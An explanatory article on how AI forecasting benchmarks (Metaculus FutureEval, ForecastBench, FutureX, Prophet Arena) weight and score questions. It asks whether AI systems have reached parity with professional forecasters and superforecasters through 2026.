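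Metaculus gives overlapping questions less weight but does not weight questions by importance. However, its scoring gives numerical questions an implicit weight. Metaculus keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so two log scores can differ by at most 6.91, and the highest possible peer score is 100 times that, or 691. On numerical questions, it uses the forecast's density instead of a probability and limits it to between 0.01 and about 35. The log scores can then differ by up to 8.16, which would allow a peer score of 816, but Metaculus gives the maximum as 408, so it must be halving the difference.

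To compare AI with people, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten leading bots into one and does the same for ten professionals. It then calculates peer scores as if these two teams were the only participants. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
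| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The last interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 would mean about 1% less. The improvement between those two seasons is much too large to be luck, unless the later questions happened to suit the bots. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, but that does not prove the teams are equal, because the summer data would also fit a lead of about six points for either side.

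In the spring results, the professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. If the two teams were equally likely to win each question, and the questions were independent, a given team would win that many less than 1% of the time. Counting wins would have given the professionals a clear victory, while the average peer score gives nearly a draw. Both methods are valid, and many users would want a log score because it gives more credit for avoiding a bad miss than for being slightly closer on an easy question.

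Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in summer 2026, and that professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

### Would different weights change the winner?

Metaculus publishes the average scores for each type of question, so anyone can recalculate the result with other weights. In spring 2026, the bot team scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 21 numerical ones. (These add up to 93 of the 99 questions.) In Q2 2025, the scores were −14.8, −32.9 and −23.2. Three alternative sets of weights give these results:

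| Weights | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | −20.03 | −1.25 |
| Yes-or-no questions only | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| One-third for each type | −23.6 | −1.35 |
| 20% yes-or-no, 10% multiple-choice, 70% numerical | −22.5 | +1.43 |

In the 2025 tournament, the professionals were ahead on all three types of question, so they would have won under any positive weights. In spring 2026, the bots would have come first if numerical questions had made up more than about 45% of the total and the other two types had kept their relative sizes. The actual share of numerical questions was about 23%. Undoing the halving of numerical scores would only have cut the professionals' lead on the 93 questions from 1.40 to 0.62.

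The last row is weak evidence that bots are now the better choice for an economist who mostly needs numbers. If scores on numerical questions vary about as much as scores on the others, an average of +3.47 over 21 questions is less than one standard error from zero. Metaculus advises against giving these comparisons much credence. It is safer to conclude that the 2026 result depends on the mix of questions, while the 2025 result did not.

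### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from templates and public data, including economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

The data questions leave little room for argument. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the preceding period. People might otherwise disagree about what counts as a riot, so the question relies on the classifications in ACLED, a database of political violence. The market questions keep the wording that someone on the platform wrote, including any ambiguity.

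ForecastBench's overall score is the mean of two averages, one for data questions and one for market questions. Each market question gets more weight because fewer of them have resolved. By August 2026, according to Dominus, the superforecasters' score was based on 521 data questions and 57 market questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each data question. With these unequal weights, the effective sample size is about 206 questions rather than 578, and smaller if the data questions are correlated.

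The Brier score also implicitly weights the questions in the market half unequally. About half of them have a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. These nearly settled questions have little influence on the score, so a forecaster's lead comes mostly from the rest.

Forecasters on ForecastBench also answer different questions because AI systems join at different times, so the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty. For each market question, its main leaderboard subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.17 where the market scores 0.20 gets −0.03, which beats the +0.01 of a forecaster who scores 0.05 where the market scores 0.04. Data questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. In the institute's simulations, rankings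 by the adjusted score correlated 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the plain Brier score.

The adjustment also softens the effect of a strange resolution. Suppose the price on a question is 5% and the resolver declares Yes on a reading that few people expected. A forecaster who also said 5% gets a very poor Brier score of 0.90 but an adjusted score of zero. Someone who said 20% because they had guessed the resolver's reading gets an adjusted score of −0.26. Lower is better, and their lead over the first forecaster is the same as it was before the adjustment. The adjustment therefore removes the penalty that everyone shares but still rewards forecasters for predicting how the resolver will read the question.

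### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown results on a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always says 50% scores 50. The published figures fit the formula. For example, a Brier score of 0.103 becomes 67.9.

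Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that this does not follow, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed. On a single question, the index is 100 times the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects 58 points for saying 70% and 70 points for saying 100%, so the index rewards exaggeration.

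This hardly matters on a leaderboard, because the square root applies to the average over many questions. With 100 independent questions that each have a 70% chance of a Yes, reporting about 70.2% on each gives the best expected index. But calculating the index for each question and then averaging, or using it to reward a model after every answer, would bring the problem back.

Index figures from different dates are also not comparable. ForecastBench turns adjusted scores back into ordinary Brier scores by adding the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, which changes as new questions resolve. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and their adjusted market score has stayed at about −0.0173. But their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because average difficulty had risen by 37%.

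### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In April 2026, the forecasting company Good Judgment used the index to argue that they had not. Superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, so the AI system's Brier score was about 50% worse. Superforecasters also led on data questions, the other half of the benchmark, so no reweighting of the halves would have put an AI system first. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its figures were correct.

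Some of Good Judgment's criticisms concern how ForecastBench tested people. The superforecasters answered many questions alone and under time pressure, and they have never answered the questions that today's AI systems face. Developers now know the question templates and can prepare for them. In its July reply to the institute, Good Judgment also objects to market questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which have little to do with the unfamiliar political crises its clients ask about.

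In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce at least as large a gap in the same direction 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. These results don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute warns that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

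Cassi's system had also passed the superforecasters on market questions, the first named AI system to do so. By 11 August, its score was 76.6 and theirs was 75.6. After adjusting for harder questions, the best AI score had risen by nearly five points since April. April's best score was 75.8, which would be about 71.8 on the August scale. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is much less certain, because it is 0.005 on the Brier score, far less than the margin of error on either side.

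Good Judgment replied that the institute had compared improving machines with a frozen human baseline. This is a fair objection to the exact ranking, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professionals had led AI by a large margin in every tournament, but the spring 2026 result of −1.25 does not fit that claim. FutureEval avoids the problem of a frozen baseline because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. Both benchmarks now put the best AI systems close to the best people.

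A third contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

### FutureX and Prophet Arena

FutureX is the only one of the four benchmarks that openly gives some kinds of question more weight than others. Its organisers publish new questions each week, collect answers on Wednesdays and release the results about two weeks later. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes four levels of question. Level 1 questions have a few options and one right answer, while Level 2 questions have several right answers that take a wide search to find. Level 3 and 4 questions are open-ended, and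 Level 4 is reserved for the more volatile outcomes.

The overall score gives the four levels weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, according to *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026). These invented scores for two AI agents show how much that can matter:

| | Official weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10% | 90 | 60 |
| Level 2 | 20% | 70 | 50 |
| Level 3 | 30% | 30 | 45 |
| Level 4 | 40% | 20 | 40 |
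| Overall, official weights | | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| Overall, equal weights | | 52.5 | 48.8 |

Agent B wins under the official weights, but Agent A wins under equal weights. The weights also apply to whole levels, so how much a question counts depends on how many others are at its level that week. If one week has 10 questions at Level 4, each counts for 4% of the total, and if the next week has 20, each counts for 2%.

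Researchers do not always use the full score. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) entered three weekly rounds in September 2026 but based its main comparison on Levels 1 and 2, because it studies probability forecasts and the other levels are open-ended. This choice suits the paper's purpose but leaves out 70% of the official weight.

Because the questions change, the weekly scores are hard to compare. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports its system's rank in each of the four weekly rounds it entered in April and May 2026, rather than relying on scores alone. FutureX also publishes an eight-week ranking of agents that took part in at least three weeks, using a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from pairwise comparisons. A method that counts only who won each comparison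 ignores the margins, and this can change the results, as the spring FutureEval tournament shows.

FutureX's protocol for past questions leaves answers that nobody can interpret out of the score instead of counting them as wrong. A model with six right answers, two wrong ones and two unreadable ones gets 75% instead of 60%. ForecastBench prevents this by treating blanks as forecasts of 50%.

Prophet Arena takes its questions and their wording from prediction market contracts. Sports made up 76% of the events in its 2025 results, so in a plain average, sports counted more than three times as much as everything else combined. An organiser could reduce sports to half of the total by multiplying the weight of each non-sports event by about 3.2. The 1,367 events would then give about as much precision as 1,000 equally weighted ones, a modest loss for anyone interested in politics or economics.

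### Importance to a user

None of the four benchmarks weights questions by importance. Metaculus lowers the weight of overlapping questions, ForecastBench balances its two sources of questions, FutureX favours its harder levels, and Prophet Arena's questions largely reflect what people like to bet on. In September 2025, ForecastBench gave the question about riots in the Philippines the same weight as one about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Among its market questions, one about 10,000 cases of bird flu counted as much as one about whether a person will step on Mars by 2030.

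Good Judgment would prefer to take topics from public and private decision-makers. This would bring the questions closer to real decisions, but a company's clients are not a neutral sample of the people affected by events, and the questions a client cares about most may be hard to resolve cleanly. Good Judgment also points out that no benchmark tests the earlier step of working out what to ask. In its own trials, AI systems wrote questions that had ambiguous resolution criteria or relied on data that did not exist.

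Even an accurate answer to the right question may not be enough for decision-makers. De Neufville argues that they struggle to use the probability of a single outcome because they also need to know why it is likely and what would change it. Cost matters to them too, since two systems with the same score could differ greatly in price. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, in which none of the eight papers on AI agents reported what the agents cost to run.

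Users can partly make up for these gaps because ForecastBench publishes individual forecasts. A health agency could select the questions about disease, discard those with criteria it finds unclear, and score the rest with its own weights or decision threshold. It would probably have enough questions to compare AI systems with each other, since some systems have answered thousands. A comparison with superforecasters would be much weaker, because only 57 of their market questions have resolved and few of those are likely to be about disease.
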